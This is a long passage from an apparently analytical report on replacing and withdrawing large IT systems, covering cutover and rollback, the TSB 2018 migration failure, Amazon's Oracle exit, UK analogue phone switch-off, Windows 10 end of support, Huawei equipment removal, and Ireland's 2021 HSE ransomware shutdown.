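The counts match and the totals differ by only £180, but staff find two larger errors when they compare the payments one at a time, using the unique number on each instruction. The new system has made one £500 payment twice and left out a £320 payment. These errors cancel out in the count and leave a difference of 500 − 320 = £180 in the total.

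The £500 instruction arrived twice because the sender's program retried it. The old system discards any instruction whose number it has already received in the past week. The new system checks only the current batch, so it missed the duplicate, which arrived after a new batch had started. Programmers extend the new system's check to a week.

The £320 payment is missing because a copying script dropped the zero at the start of the account number, so the new system could not find the account. The bank used this script only for 400 accounts that it had taken over from a building society. All of their numbers start with zero, but only one of the accounts received a payment that day. If staff had corrected only that account by hand, payments to the other 399 would have failed after cutover.

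The engineers correct the script, reload the 400 accounts and run the same day's payments through the new system again. This time the results agree. The bank still waits for the end of the month, when it also pays interest and handles many salaries, before setting a cutover date.

When the old and new systems produce different results, sometimes the old one is wrong. If it has rounded interest incorrectly for years, it may be easiest to have the new system copy the mistake during the comparison and correct it just before cutover. Otherwise thousands of expected mismatches could hide an unexpected one. If a hospital is replacing its record program because the program mixes up doses, pharmacists have to check the new program's output against the original prescriptions rather than the old program's output.

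### Cutover and the last chance to go back

At cutover, engineers stop new entries on the old system, wait for the last changes to reach the new one, compare the totals again and switch users to the new system. This may take minutes if the copy is almost up to date, or a weekend if the data has to move between two companies.

Engineers can easily return to the old system until the new one accepts its first live entry. After that, the old system is out of date unless they copy each new change back to it, and they need to test this copying before cutover. One team that AWS describes built and tested its rollback plan as the last step before its move. Returning is no longer possible once the new system holds something the old one cannot store, such as a new type of account, or once the old system's owner switches it off.

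The chance to return to the old system may close before anyone knows whether the new one works. Suppose a bank switches systems on Saturday evening, has to open at 8:00 a.m. on Monday and needs six hours to switch back. It has to decide whether to switch back by 2:00 a.m. on Monday, before most customers have tried to log in.

### One step or many

In a single-step cutover, often called a "big bang", all users move to the new system at once. The organisation doesn't have to keep two live systems consistent for long, and it can stop paying for the old one sooner. But any fault that testers missed can affect every user, and the new system has to handle the full load from its first day.

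The programmer Martin Fowler named the main alternative in 2004 after the strangler fig, a plant that grows around a tree and gradually takes its place. Engineers put a shared entry point in front of the old system, which at first still receives every request. They then rebuild one function, such as changes of address, and set the entry point to send those requests to the new system. If the new function fails, they send the requests back to the old one. They move the remaining functions in the same way until the old system no longer handles any requests.

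Piecemeal replacement has its own risks. Both systems need the same data, so a customer's address changed in the new system must reach the old one before it prints the next statement. If the shared entry point fails, users lose access to both systems. Some old programs are so tangled that engineers cannot separate one function without rewriting several others. Managers may also lose interest once the easy functions have moved, leaving the organisation with two systems to maintain.

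Engineers can also move users in groups, which limits the damage from a fault and lets the load on the new system grow gradually. This works best when people in different groups rarely work together. A hospital can move one clinic first, but it will have trouble if a patient's surgeon and anaesthetist use different record systems.

### TSB, April 2018

TSB once belonged to Lloyds Banking Group and still ran on Lloyds' computers when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. Sabadell planned to move TSB to a British version of its own banking platform and expected the move to save about £160 million a year. TSB had no immediate need to leave, because Lloyds' platform was stable and TSB's contract allowed it to stay until 2024.

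TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and its mobile app, and moved most of the rest over one weekend. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, TSB thought moving customers in stages between two companies' platforms would be difficult and expensive, and that Lloyds would resist it. Some customers would have been unable to see all their accounts in one place. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure at TSB's request, agreed that moving in a single step was fastest, cheapest and least complex. But Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* says the review found that TSB had not thought enough about the risks or given its board a full range of alternatives.

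TSB planned backwards from a target date at the end of 2017. It fell behind and, before finishing a new plan, publicly promised to move in early 2018. Testing ran late again. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers, found in its *Final Notice* (2022) that TSB ran some tests at the same time instead of in sequence and reduced the scope of others. The last tests ended the day before the board met to approve the move.

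The new platform had two data centres that shared the live workload. TSB had planned to test how online banking performed with both running, but it accepted a proposal from SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, to test only one. According to the review passages that Tech Monitor quotes, TSB had no separate environment for such tests, so engineers had to test on the live platform without disturbing the services already there. Moving those services early, usually a precaution, made the rest harder to test.

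TSB moved the data between 20 and 22 April 2018. Every account arrived correct "to the penny", according to TSB (2019). But the two data centres, which should have been identical, had some different settings, and customers' online sessions failed. Up to 1.9 million customers could not reach their accounts online, according to Which?'s *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis* (2018). Many phoned instead and overloaded the call centres, and others queued in branches whose systems were slow. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the missing test would probably have revealed the fault in the data centres. Parallel running of payments might well not have revealed it, because the payment systems worked.

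TSB could not go back to the old platform. It had given Lloyds notice shortly before the move, and so gave up its right to have another company run a copy of that platform. Once the data had moved, TSB had very little time to stop Lloyds' platform from going out of use. TSB had judged that losing its main suppliers' services for more than 24 hours would seriously affect its business. But its incident plans covered only the first 48 hours, and its rehearsals assumed repairs within a few days. Some problems with online banking eased within three days, while others lasted weeks. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December.

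TSB's board disputes parts of the review, and the bank points out that it had held nine successful dress rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But the pilot covered only about three people for every 10,000 customers. If TSB had next moved 50,000 customers and the same share had lost access, about 19,000 people would have been affected instead of 1.9 million. IBM, which TSB called in to help, described a similar migration at another financial organisation. That organisation made and reversed several trial moves, then opened the new platform to the project team, staff and selected customers before everyone else.

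*TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown* (Lunn, 2019) puts the cost of the failure to TSB at £330 million. That is about two years of the expected savings, and regulators later fined the bank another £48.65 million. But TSB replaced its platform, and said that by November 2019 it was having no more IT incidents than other banks. The case is therefore a better argument against a rushed cutover than against replacement.

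### Amazon's move off Oracle

Amazon's consumer business moved off Oracle databases in many small steps. In *Amazon Completes Migration of 75PB*, Barr (2019), who worked for AWS, announced that the business had turned off its last Oracle database. CIO Dive reported that, according to the announcement, more than 100 teams had moved 75 petabytes (75,000 terabytes) from 7,500 databases over several years, with "little or no downtime". The figures exclude some third-party programs that worked only with Oracle.

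Amazon closed its old Oracle data warehouse on 1 November 2018 and planned to have moved 88% of its Oracle databases by the end of that year, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS CEO Andy Jassy confirms Oracle data warehouse switch-off at Amazon* (2018). Because the databases moved separately, a fault in one affected only part of the business.

One such fault occurred at an Amazon warehouse in Ohio on Prime Day, the company's big annual sale, in July 2018. The warehouse had moved off Oracle's database, and its new one slowed down and at times stopped, according to CRN's *Amazon's Move Off Oracle Led To Thousands Of Delayed Deliveries*, which summarises a CNBC story about an internal Amazon report. This delayed 15,000 packages and wasted $90,000 in labour, according to Business Insider's *A huge Amazon warehouse Prime Day outage*.

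Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, called CNBC's report erroneous but confirmed that the database had been very slow for a time. CIO Dive reported that the warehouse's program had created too many savepoints, which are markers that let a database undo part of a task. The team knew before the move that Oracle and the new database handle savepoints differently, but still ran into trouble.

Nearly all the evidence for this success comes from Amazon, which sells the databases it moved to and, as TechTarget noted, wanted to earn money from the story. Amazon's claim that it left Oracle is credible, but the phrase "little or no downtime" does not cover slowdowns like the one in Ohio. Amazon also has far more database engineers than a hospital or a ministry. Many of Amazon's customers still use Oracle, and by August 2026 AWS was offering Oracle's database in 22 of its cloud regions, according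 to Amazon's *Oracle and AWS Deepen Strategic Collaboration* (2026).

### Old systems in government

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, identified the ten critical systems that most needed modernising. By February 2025, agencies had finished three of them, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). One of the three, at the government's personnel office, was 34 years old in 2019. Work on the other seven was under way, but one had no completion date and another was not due until 2035. On GAO's wider 2019 list of 65 systems, agencies had finished 28, were working on 34 and had not started three.

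GAO gives specific reasons for only some of the delays. The health department postponed the end of one project by five years, to 2035, because of funding, and the date also depends on how many tribal and urban Indian organisations take part. The project's system supports patient care in the Indian Health Service. This system and one other of the ten are also among the 11 that GAO considered most in need of modernising in 2025.

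The reasons for delays on the 2025 list are similar. The Defense Department manages contracts with a 60-year-old system. It had a plan to modernise the system in 2015 but never carried it out, because the money went to other priorities. The agriculture and transport departments had not yet awarded contracts to modernise their systems. GAO does not list technical impossibility as a reason for any of the delays. Agencies may find it easier to blame their budgets than their own management, though, and GAO says poor project management also causes delays.

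The Department of Veterans Affairs provides the strongest support for the infeasibility claim in GAO's report. Since 2001 it has abandoned three attempts to modernise its patient records because of poor planning, high costs and slow progress. A fourth attempt began in 2017 and reached five medical centres before the department paused it in 2023 over complaints from veterans and clinicians. The department added a sixth site in 2024 and announced that it would resume the planned work at four more. Moving one site at a time allowed it to stop when users complained, but after more than two decades most of its hospitals still had the old system.

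The Audit Office of South Australia reported in its *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) that 195 of 812 applications across nine agencies were legacy, meaning roughly that they were past their supported life and too costly, risky or impractical to keep. Of these, 148 were key business applications. Agencies mainly blamed tight budgets and staff shortages. In a wider survey of 18 agencies, ten estimated that upgrading or replacing their old systems would cost a combined A$435 million, and 14 lacked some or all of the money they needed.

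Some agencies retired old applications during the audit. By the end of April 2026, the state had committed A$225 million and spent A$113 million from its A$326.5 million fund for digital projects. The auditors did not verify the agencies' survey answers.

These audits show that many agencies have not replaced their old systems. They don't show that replacement is impossible, because neither describes a capable team that had enough money and time but failed for a reason no other team could avoid. People who use a system that has gone 30 years without funding for a replacement may find the difference hard to see, but it matters to a government that wants to act, because the government can provide money, staff and a deadline.

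### How often large IT projects go wrong

Nobody keeps a complete count of failed replacements, and organisations rarely publicise the ones they abandon. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied IT projects more generally in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2011) and found an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects. One project in six went over budget by an average of 200%, so the rest must have cost slightly less than planned on average.

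This study measured cost overruns rather than failures, and it included projects that did not replace an existing system. Still, a hospital that sets aside a 27% reserve for a migration has a good chance of not needing it, and a smaller chance of needing several times as much. If the money runs out halfway, the old system has to stay in use, so the hospital should maintain it until the new one has worked reliably in use.

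GAO found that air traffic modernisation projects at the US Federal Aviation Administration take more than 12 years on average after they are planned. One reason is that the agency did not always divide its projects into manageable parts. A project this long has to continue through several changes of budget and leadership.

### AI and old code

Many old systems use COBOL, which few programmers still learn. Eight of the 11 systems on GAO's 2025 list use COBOL or another outdated language. AI models can translate old programs into newer languages and help explain what the programs do, which could remove one reason for leaving old systems in place.

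The largest measurements so far come from companies' own code, most of it much newer than COBOL. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over a year. An AI model generated about 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the model halved the time they needed. Google's engineers know their code and have good tests for it, so an agency with a 50-year-old program and no tests would probably save less. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so these figures are probably a low estimate of what they can do with well-tested code.

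Checking the translation is a major difficulty in migrating COBOL programs. *Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (2025) describes a tool from IBM researchers that works out which inputs would send a COBOL program down its different paths, and turns them into tests. It then runs the same tests on the Java translation and compares the results, using stand-ins for databases and other outside systems. This is like parallel running for small pieces of a program. It can catch translation errors early, but the stand-ins may hide differences between the real databases.

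Old code was a problem in many of these cases, but seldom the only one. TSB's failure came from settings and capacity as well as code, and the agencies GAO reviewed lacked funding, contracts and complete plans. If a replacement takes 48 months and programmers spend 12 of them translating code, using AI to cut the translation to one month would still leave a 37-month project, unless AI also sped up testing and the search for dependencies. AI may help more by lowering the cost. The Defense Department has struggled since 2015 to fund a replacement for its contract system, and a smaller request might have a better chance of approval.

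## Retiring a platform in phases

Owners of platforms such as telephone networks and operating systems usually retire them by phased decommissioning, in announced steps spread over several years. They depend on millions of other people to replace their own equipment, and some of those people don't know that they use the platform. A bank migrating its accounts can move every customer in one weekend because it controls the accounts.

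### From notice to shutdown

The platform's owner first announces a closing date. In the *Fixed telecoms modernisation charter*, British telephone companies have promised to announce the date at least 12 months before they begin to switch off a network. That is plenty of time to replace a household telephone, but the owner of an old lift may need longer to find out that its emergency phone uses the network, order a part and test it.

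The owner then closes the platform to new users, because they would otherwise replace some of those who leave. Suppose a platform has 1.8 million users and 50,000 leave each month. It would empty in three years if nobody joined, but in five if 20,000 people joined each month. Openreach, the BT subsidiary that runs most of Britain's telephone lines, stopped selling analogue lines in September 2023, more than three years before the closing date (Shurmer, 2025, *Updated WLR Commitments*). It could not stop other companies from selling devices that need those lines. Which?'s *Closing the Gaps* reports that three in seven of the largest providers of personal alarms still sold analogue ones in 2025.

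The next step is to make staying less attractive. Openreach (2025) announced three price rises for 2026, taking the basic monthly rental it charges telephone companies from £10.65 to £12.78 in April, £17.04 in July and £21.30 in October. Higher prices can also reflect the rising cost per line as customers leave. If a network costs £200 million a year to run however many people use it, each line has to bring in £20 a year when there are 10 million, but £1,000 when only 200,000 remain. A software company can instead end support and stop fixing security faults. Those who keep using the software then face a growing risk, whether or not they understand it.

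### Planned outages

Owners can find unknown users by switching a platform off briefly and waiting for complaints. Engineers call this a brownout or a scream test. They usually begin with a short outage at a quiet time and make later ones longer. GitHub, a service where programmers store code, ended one use of passwords this way in 2021. It refused them for a few hours on 30 June and 28 July, then permanently from 13 August. A programmer whose automated job failed on 30 June had six weeks to fix it.

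Google has used planned outages on a service it had no plans to retire. Chubby, which helps Google's programs coordinate, failed so rarely that engineers were building programs that could not run without it. Google began switching it off briefly in any quarter with too few real failures, so engineers discovered these dependencies early.

An outage reveals only the users who try to connect while it lasts. If a program connects once a month at a random time, a two-hour outage has about a 1 in 365 chance of detecting it. The owner can find more of these programs in connection records, as engineers do before a migration.

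Test outages are dangerous if users may not notice that they have lost service. Someone who wears an alarm pendant may not press it for a year, and may have fallen when they do. Virgin Media, a British telephone and broadband company, disconnected alarm users who had not responded to its messages about moving to a digital line, so their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre. Ofcom (2025), the telecoms regulator, found that this had put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk of harm, and fined the company £23.8 million. Virgin Media now keeps contacting such customers instead of disconnecting them.

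Telephone companies have agreed on safer ways to find alarm users. Under the *Telecoms modernisation non voluntary migration checklist*, they try to get data from every local authority they serve, and they check which lines have called an alarm centre. These checks miss people who bought an alarm privately and set it to call a relative. Which? points out that nobody has a central list of private alarm users.

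### After the shutdown

After the platform is shut down, the owner still has to deal with its data, equipment and access rights. The law or professional rules require some records to be archived. English hospitals, for example, generally keep an adult's records for eight years after the last treatment. Staff need to be able to read the archive without the old program, so a clerk should look up some old patients' records in it before technicians dismantle the servers.

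The owner then deletes the remaining data, including backups and any copies that suppliers hold. If the data is encrypted, destroying every copy of the key makes the data unreadable, even on lost backup tapes.

Technicians also revoke the credentials that gave the old platform access to other systems. Otherwise, an intruder could find an old credential years later and use an account that nobody checks any more. The owner should keep paying for the platform's domain name. If the registration lapses, somebody else can register the name and receive whatever forgotten devices still send there.

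Owners may have to prove that they properly destroyed retired equipment. A Utah broadband provider agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm it had done so for equipment covered by a US removal programme, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

### The last users

A high success rate can leave many people behind. If a telephone company moves 98% of ten million lines, 200,000 remain. Suppose 5% of all the lines serve someone with a personal alarm, and these people move more slowly than others:

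| | Lines at the start | Share moved | Lines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a personal alarm | 500,000 | 90% | 50,000 |
| Without one | 9,500,000 | 98.4% | 150,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 98% | 200,000 |

Alarm users were one in twenty customers at the start and are now one in four. If the company closes the network and 1% of alarm users need help in the following month, 500 people could press a button that no longer works. The company needs to count the remaining alarm users separately, because the overall percentage doesn't show how many there are.

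Customers who can move easily tend to go first, often when they renew a contract. The provider Zen Internet told ISPreview, a broadband news site, that those who remain tend to be reluctant to move or to have more specialised equipment. Sending more messages may not help much, because almost one in three people have ignored messages from a service provider, according to BT research in CSPA's *Digital landline switchover* (2026). Telephone companies conceded in the *PSTN non-voluntary migration checklist* (2024) that they would never be able to engage every customer.

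Organisations also lose track of their own lines. Openreach warns of old, forgotten lines in switchboards and plant rooms, according to ITPro's *Openreach issues last-ditch warning over legacy business lines*. Britain's fire and rescue services began looking for their lines six years ago and found more than 5,000, including some that control rooms use for emergency calls. Raising the price does little to make customers switch if they have forgotten the line and pay the bill automatically.

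### Britain's analogue telephone network

Openreach announced in 2017 that it would close the analogue network by the end of 2025, according to ITPro's *Time is running out to switch to digital phone lines*. The network was wearing out and suppliers no longer made parts for it. Its replacement carries calls over the internet, and most households only have to plug their telephone into a router.

The change was riskier for the 1.8 million households with telecare, alarms that call for help over the telephone line. Which? reports that two people died, one in June and one in November 2023, when their alarms failed after the switch. The government then told telephone companies to stop moving people without their consent until protections improved. In tests of analogue alarms on digital lines, the industry's trade association found that 2.3% to 3.4% of calls failed, while a consultancy put the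 rate at 5%. Without failure rates for the old network, these figures do not show how much worse the alarms had become.

In May 2024 BT postponed the closure to the end of January 2027. It wanted to better protect vulnerable customers, and the delay would also let most customers move from copper to fibre in a single switch, according to Computer Weekly's *BT Group pushes back digital switchover deadline*. Silver Voices, which campaigns for older people, called the delay "a token concession" in the BBC's *BT scraps digital landline switch deadline*.

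The number of analogue lines in the UK fell from 6.5 million at the end of 2024 to 3.6 million a year later (Hansard, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the telecoms minister, Ian Murray, wrote that the industry had moved more than 96% of 35.2 million lines (Jackson, 2026), which would leave at most about 1.4 million. But 35.2 million was the network's peak in 2000, and many households have since given up their landlines, so the percentage overstates how many people the industry has moved.

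Openreach had just under a million lines left to move in October, down from more than 16 million when the programme began. It had moved about 40,000 a week over the previous year. At that pace, about half a million would remain on 31 January.

Most of those customers will not lose their phone service that day. Openreach will move lines to a temporary service for essential calls, which works from the exchange and needs no new equipment at home. Openreach will also keep broadband running where possible (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*). Telephone companies will pay at least £35 a month per line for the temporary service, which gives them good reason to move customers off it quickly. The service cannot replace about 44,000 special business connections, some of them in hospitals and emergency services, which will stop working unless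 their owners act. Virgin Media O2 and KCOM, which run their own networks, will close them later in 2027.

The Digital Poverty Alliance, a charity, wants the UK's switch to digital landlines delayed until 2030. In *DPA backs calls to delay digital landline switchover to 2030*, it cites research in which nearly 60% of people over 50 did not know about the switch. Jackson (2026) reports in *Poverty Alliance fears mass UK broadband and phone cut-offs in Jan 2027* that the charity also knows of people who lost their internet for months after their provider moved them, having contacted them only by emails that ended up in spam folders.

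Power cuts are the strongest reason for allowing more time. The old network powered the telephone, while a digital line needs power in the home. Torcuil Crichton, the MP for the Western Isles, said that power cuts there often take out the telephone, internet and mobile signal together, according to IBTimes UK's *Rural Residents Fear Landline Switchover Could Cut Off Emergency Calls*. The rules only require a backup battery to last an hour. If the power is off for 24 hours and there is no mobile signal, someone who falls may be unable to call for help for 23 hours, far longer than any outage that could reasonably be tolerated. A battery that lasts a day would solve this for many homes on full fibre, as long as the exchange has its own backup power.

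### Windows 10

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, ten years after releasing it. Unlike the telephone companies, it did not switch anything off, so Windows 10 PCs still work, but they become easier to attack without security updates. In July 2026 Lansweeper, which makes software for tracking organisations' devices, found an average of 1,903 known vulnerabilities on Windows 10 machines and 652 on Windows 11 machines, according to Help Net Security's *The Windows 10 hangover is becoming a security problem* (2026).

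Extended security updates give Windows 10 users more time. Home users can pay $30 once to cover up to ten PCs, or get the updates free by saving their settings to a Microsoft account. The updates were due to end in October 2026, but in June Microsoft extended them to 12 October 2027, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 10 support quietly extended until Oct 2027* (2026). Sims reports in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027* that Microsoft dropped some of its conditions for free updates in most of Europe after a consumer organisation objected.

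Businesses can buy updates for up to three years, at a price that starts at $61 per PC and doubles each year. A hospital with 1,000 old PCs would pay $61,000 in the first year and $244,000 in the third. The three-year total would be $427 per PC, enough to pay for much of a new one. According to *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026), the rising price was the main reason users were switching by October 2026.

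Estimates of how many machines still run Windows 10 vary. Lansweeper found it on 16.9% of Windows devices in July 2026, while the PC maker HP told investors in May that about 30% of installed PCs still had it, according to Windows Latest's *HP admits 30% of PCs still run Windows 10, rejecting Windows 11* (2026). Lansweeper's figure probably reflects well-managed office networks. HP has a reason to emphasise how many old PCs remain, because it sells replacements. Both shares have probably fallen since.

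Windows 11 was four years old when support for Windows 10 ended, but it needs a security chip that many older PCs lack. Lansweeper found that only 2.8% of the Windows 10 machines it tracked could not run Windows 11. Sims, using figures from the PC maker Dell, estimates that hundreds of millions out of about a billion cannot. The estimates may differ because organisations replace their PCs more often than households do. A memory shortage has also made new PCs more expensive.

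Healthcare and pharmaceutical organisations have the highest share of Windows 10 devices in Lansweeper's data. Some of their PCs control specialised equipment that the manufacturer has certified only with Windows 10. A hospital may have to keep such a PC and separate it from the rest of its network until the manufacturer certifies a newer operating system.

### Huawei equipment in the United States and Britain

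The US and British governments decided that equipment from the Chinese company Huawei was a security risk in telephone networks. A US programme pays smaller telephone companies to remove, destroy and replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer.

The law gave each company a year from its first payment to finish the work. But Congress provided only $1.9 billion for work that would cost about $5 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, therefore initially paid companies only part of their costs and repeatedly extended their deadlines. Congress covered the $3 billion shortfall in late 2024. Full payments began in 2025, with a new deadline of 8 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026).

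In April 2026 the FCC refused two requests for more time because the applicants had not shown why they needed it (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*, 2026). A month later it granted 26 requests. Half of those companies blamed supply problems and seven blamed permits. One had to wait for permission to move a migratory bird's nest, and another had to fly materials to sites in Alaska by helicopter. In June the FCC gave four more companies an extra three to six months (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026).

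By then, companies had completed 53 of the 126 projects, up from 13 in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). With extensions of at most six months, the remaining companies should have finished by about November 2026.

Britain gave its companies more time and no compensation. In July 2020 the government announced that they could not buy new Huawei equipment for 5G, the latest generation of mobile network, after the end of that year. They would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected this to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two to three years. BT put its own share at about £500 million.

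In 2022 the government turned the plan into legal orders, with fines of up to 10% of turnover. It also postponed an earlier deadline, for the core systems that route calls and data, from January to December 2023. BT still missed the new date for a small part of its older mobile services. The companies have another year to finish removing the 5G equipment.

The estimated cost of removing equipment can depend on when operators would otherwise have replaced it. In July 2026, the research arm of GSMA, the mobile industry's association, estimated that removing Chinese equipment in the European Union would cost operators €30 billion to €40 billion, while the European Commission's figures add up to €10 billion to €13 billion. The Commission counted only mobile networks, but critics also object that GSMA included upgrades that operators would have made anyway, according to Mediasat's *Відмова від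 Huawei обійдеться операторам ЄС утричі дорожче, ніж рахував Брюссель* (2026). If an operator has to spend €100,000 on a new base station two years early, the early purchase costs it about €10,000 more at 5% interest, plus any disruption. The whole €100,000 is an extra cost only if the operator would never have replaced the old station.

### Costs, substitutes and deadlines

| | First deadline | Current deadline | Latest position |
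|---|---|---|---|
| British telephone network | End of 2025 | 31 January 2027 for Openreach | Under 1 million Openreach lines left in October 2026 |
| Windows 10 | 14 October 2025 | October 2027 for home updates, October 2028 for business updates | On 17% to 30% of PCs in mid-2026 |
| Huawei in the US | One year after first payment | 8 May 2026, plus up to six months for 30 companies | 73 of 126 projects unfinished in June 2026 |
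| Huawei in British 5G | End of 2027 | End of 2027 | One year left |

These timetables are much longer than the six months the US government allowed in 2026 for phasing out an AI supplier.

Microsoft left most of the cost to users, who had to buy new PCs or pay for updates. The governments that are leaving Windows, by contrast, are doing so by choice. British telephone companies pay for engineers' visits and some backup batteries, but many customers and alarm services have to replace their own equipment. British mobile companies pay to remove Huawei equipment and can pass some of the cost on to customers.

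In the United States, the public paid indirectly. The FCC borrowed $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repaid it with money from an auction of radio frequencies (Krishnan, 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*). The auction raised about $3.5 billion (Stan, 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B*). Such money normally goes to the Treasury anyway, so taxpayers gave up income.

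In every case, the main function had a substitute from the start. Digital lines carried calls, Windows 11 ran on newer PCs, and Ericsson and Nokia sold mobile network equipment. The gaps were in particular functions and places, such as alarms, service during power cuts, certified medical equipment and remote masts. An owner that checks only for a substitute for the main function will probably set its deadline too early.

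None of the deadlines was completely binding. Microsoft's was the least strict for users, because they could pay for more time or carry on without updates. The FCC could withhold money, but it extended the deadline for most applicants. Openreach's current date seems firmer because suppliers no longer make parts, and the temporary service lets it close the old network without cutting off most of the remaining households.

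### Do extensions show that withdrawal is infeasible?

The owners of such systems set retirement dates, miss them and set new ones, which could support the view that society can't withdraw these systems. Each extension also gives users a reason to expect another. After Microsoft set a second date for home users, Windows Latest thought a third was quite possible.

The usual reply is that owners are choosing to take longer rather than spend more. If 200,000 homes each need a visit and an engineer can make four visits a day, the work takes 50,000 engineer-days. That is 200 working days for 250 engineers, or 50 for 1,000. The US programme fits this reply well. Congress withheld most of the money for several years and little equipment was removed, but the number of completed projects quadrupled in the six months to June 2026, after full funding arrived.

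It fits the British telephone network less well. More engineers could have made more visits in 2023, but not to alarm users whom nobody had identified. Money also does little to shorten delays caused by nesting birds or an Alaskan winter. Some of the extra time was therefore necessary, although owners could have used the years before the first deadline better.

A better test is whether the number of remaining users keeps falling between deadline extensions. It has fallen quickly on the British network and in the US programme. Infobae's *Reino Unido se prepara para desconectar millones de líneas telefónicas* (2026) reports that Norway and Spain have already closed their copper networks. The claim of infeasibility would be much more convincing if an owner had extended its deadline three times while the number of users stayed the same.

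Extensions also carry risks. Telephone customers have to rely on a network with more and more faults, and a hospital with unsupported PCs is easier to attack. An owner can accept these risks for a year or two if the old platform still works reasonably well, but not if the platform itself is putting people in danger.

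## Emergency withdrawal and working without the system

When a platform is endangering people, somebody has to switch it off within hours, often before anyone knows exactly what is wrong. The owner can't give users a year's notice, and the people who depend on the platform have to work without it until engineers repair or replace it.

### Deciding before the facts are in

Suppose a hospital suspects that an intruder is spreading through its network. Disconnecting the network would stop the intruder but lose the hospital one day of normal work. Waiting for proof would lose nothing if the alarm is false, but 100 days if it is true. On these figures, the hospital should disconnect if it puts the chance of an intruder above 1%. This calculation is too simple, because a day without records can also harm patients, but it shows why managers may disconnect everything before they know much about the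 threat.

Technicians usually cut connections before they switch off machines. Cutting the internet link stops an outside intruder from sending commands, and cutting the links between sites stops malicious software from spreading from one hospital to the next. Switching a machine off stops any damage still under way, but also erases evidence held in its memory. Either step can disable email and telephones, so the people in charge need each other's mobile numbers on paper.

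Staff then move to manual work, and managers rank functions by how long each can go without minimum service. Technicians rebuild machines from copies they know are clean. They can't just restore last night's backup, because the intruder may have been inside for weeks and the backup may contain a way back in. When the systems return, somebody has to type in everything staff wrote on paper.

If the danger is a fault in one program, such as an error that produces wrong doses, the hospital can keep using its network, telephones and other programs, but it still has to take most of the same steps.

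### Ireland's health service, May 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, which include 54 acute hospitals. On 18 March 2021 an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The intruder then spent eight weeks inside the HSE's network, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE commissioned.

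On 12 May Beaumont Hospital in Dublin warned the HSE about malicious activity, and the next day the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about unresolved threats. The HSE did not open an investigation. Beaumont and the Department of Health had better monitoring and blocked the attack on their own networks.

At about 1:00 a.m. on Friday 14 May, the intruder started ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so their owner can't read them without a key. Hospitals began reporting encrypted systems at 2:50 a.m. The HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. This shut the intruder out, but it also cut staff off from systems that the ransomware had not reached.

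The HSE decided this without analysing which clinical services depended on which systems, and some hospitals objected that it had not considered the risks of disconnecting them so suddenly. It was probably still the right decision, because nobody could tell that night which machines were safe. HSE managers later estimated that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of its systems.

#### How care continued

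Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory and imaging systems, payroll, email and networked telephones. They used mobile phones, fax machines and face-to-face meetings instead. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected. That morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services.

Doctors ordered laboratory tests on handwritten forms. Staff carried the forms to the laboratory, where others typed them in, and results came back the same way. Hospitals could still take X-rays but could not look at old ones or share new ones. One hospital that lost its appointment list could deal only with patients who brought their letters. A surgeon phoned a family doctor to find a patient who was due for an operation, but the patient had already had it.

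Radiotherapy stopped at five centres. The HSE arranged urgent treatment in private hospitals, but staff could not open the treatment plans of some patients who were partway through a course. Staff had to take new images of these patients before treatment could safely continue.

The HSE had no list of which systems to restore first. For the first week it relied mainly on a list of essential services drawn up for EU security rules, and it did not formally prioritise patient care systems until the eleventh day. PwC thought an earlier focus on patient care would have reduced the harm. Ireland's Defence Forces helped set up a coordination centre.

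#### Recovery and cost

The attackers demanded almost $20 million, and the HSE refused to pay. The attackers published the decryption key anyway on 20 May. By 14 June, technicians had decrypted about 47% of the servers and restored about 51% of the applications. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, they had recovered all the servers and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. Hospitals with signs of an intruder reconnected in stages, first to internal systems without internet access, then to a few internet services, then to everything.

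PwC could not say whether the HSE would have recovered fully without the key. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time, and its backup equipment was designed to restore one system at a time. This is worrying because the recovery depended on a decision by criminals.

The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, about 0.2% of its annual budget, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. That figure excludes costs at hospitals run by independent organisations, much of the staff time, and the work of keeping paper records and typing them in later. Some data was permanently lost. The HSE also expected to spend almost €657 million over seven years on better security, though much of that would have been necessary even without the attack.

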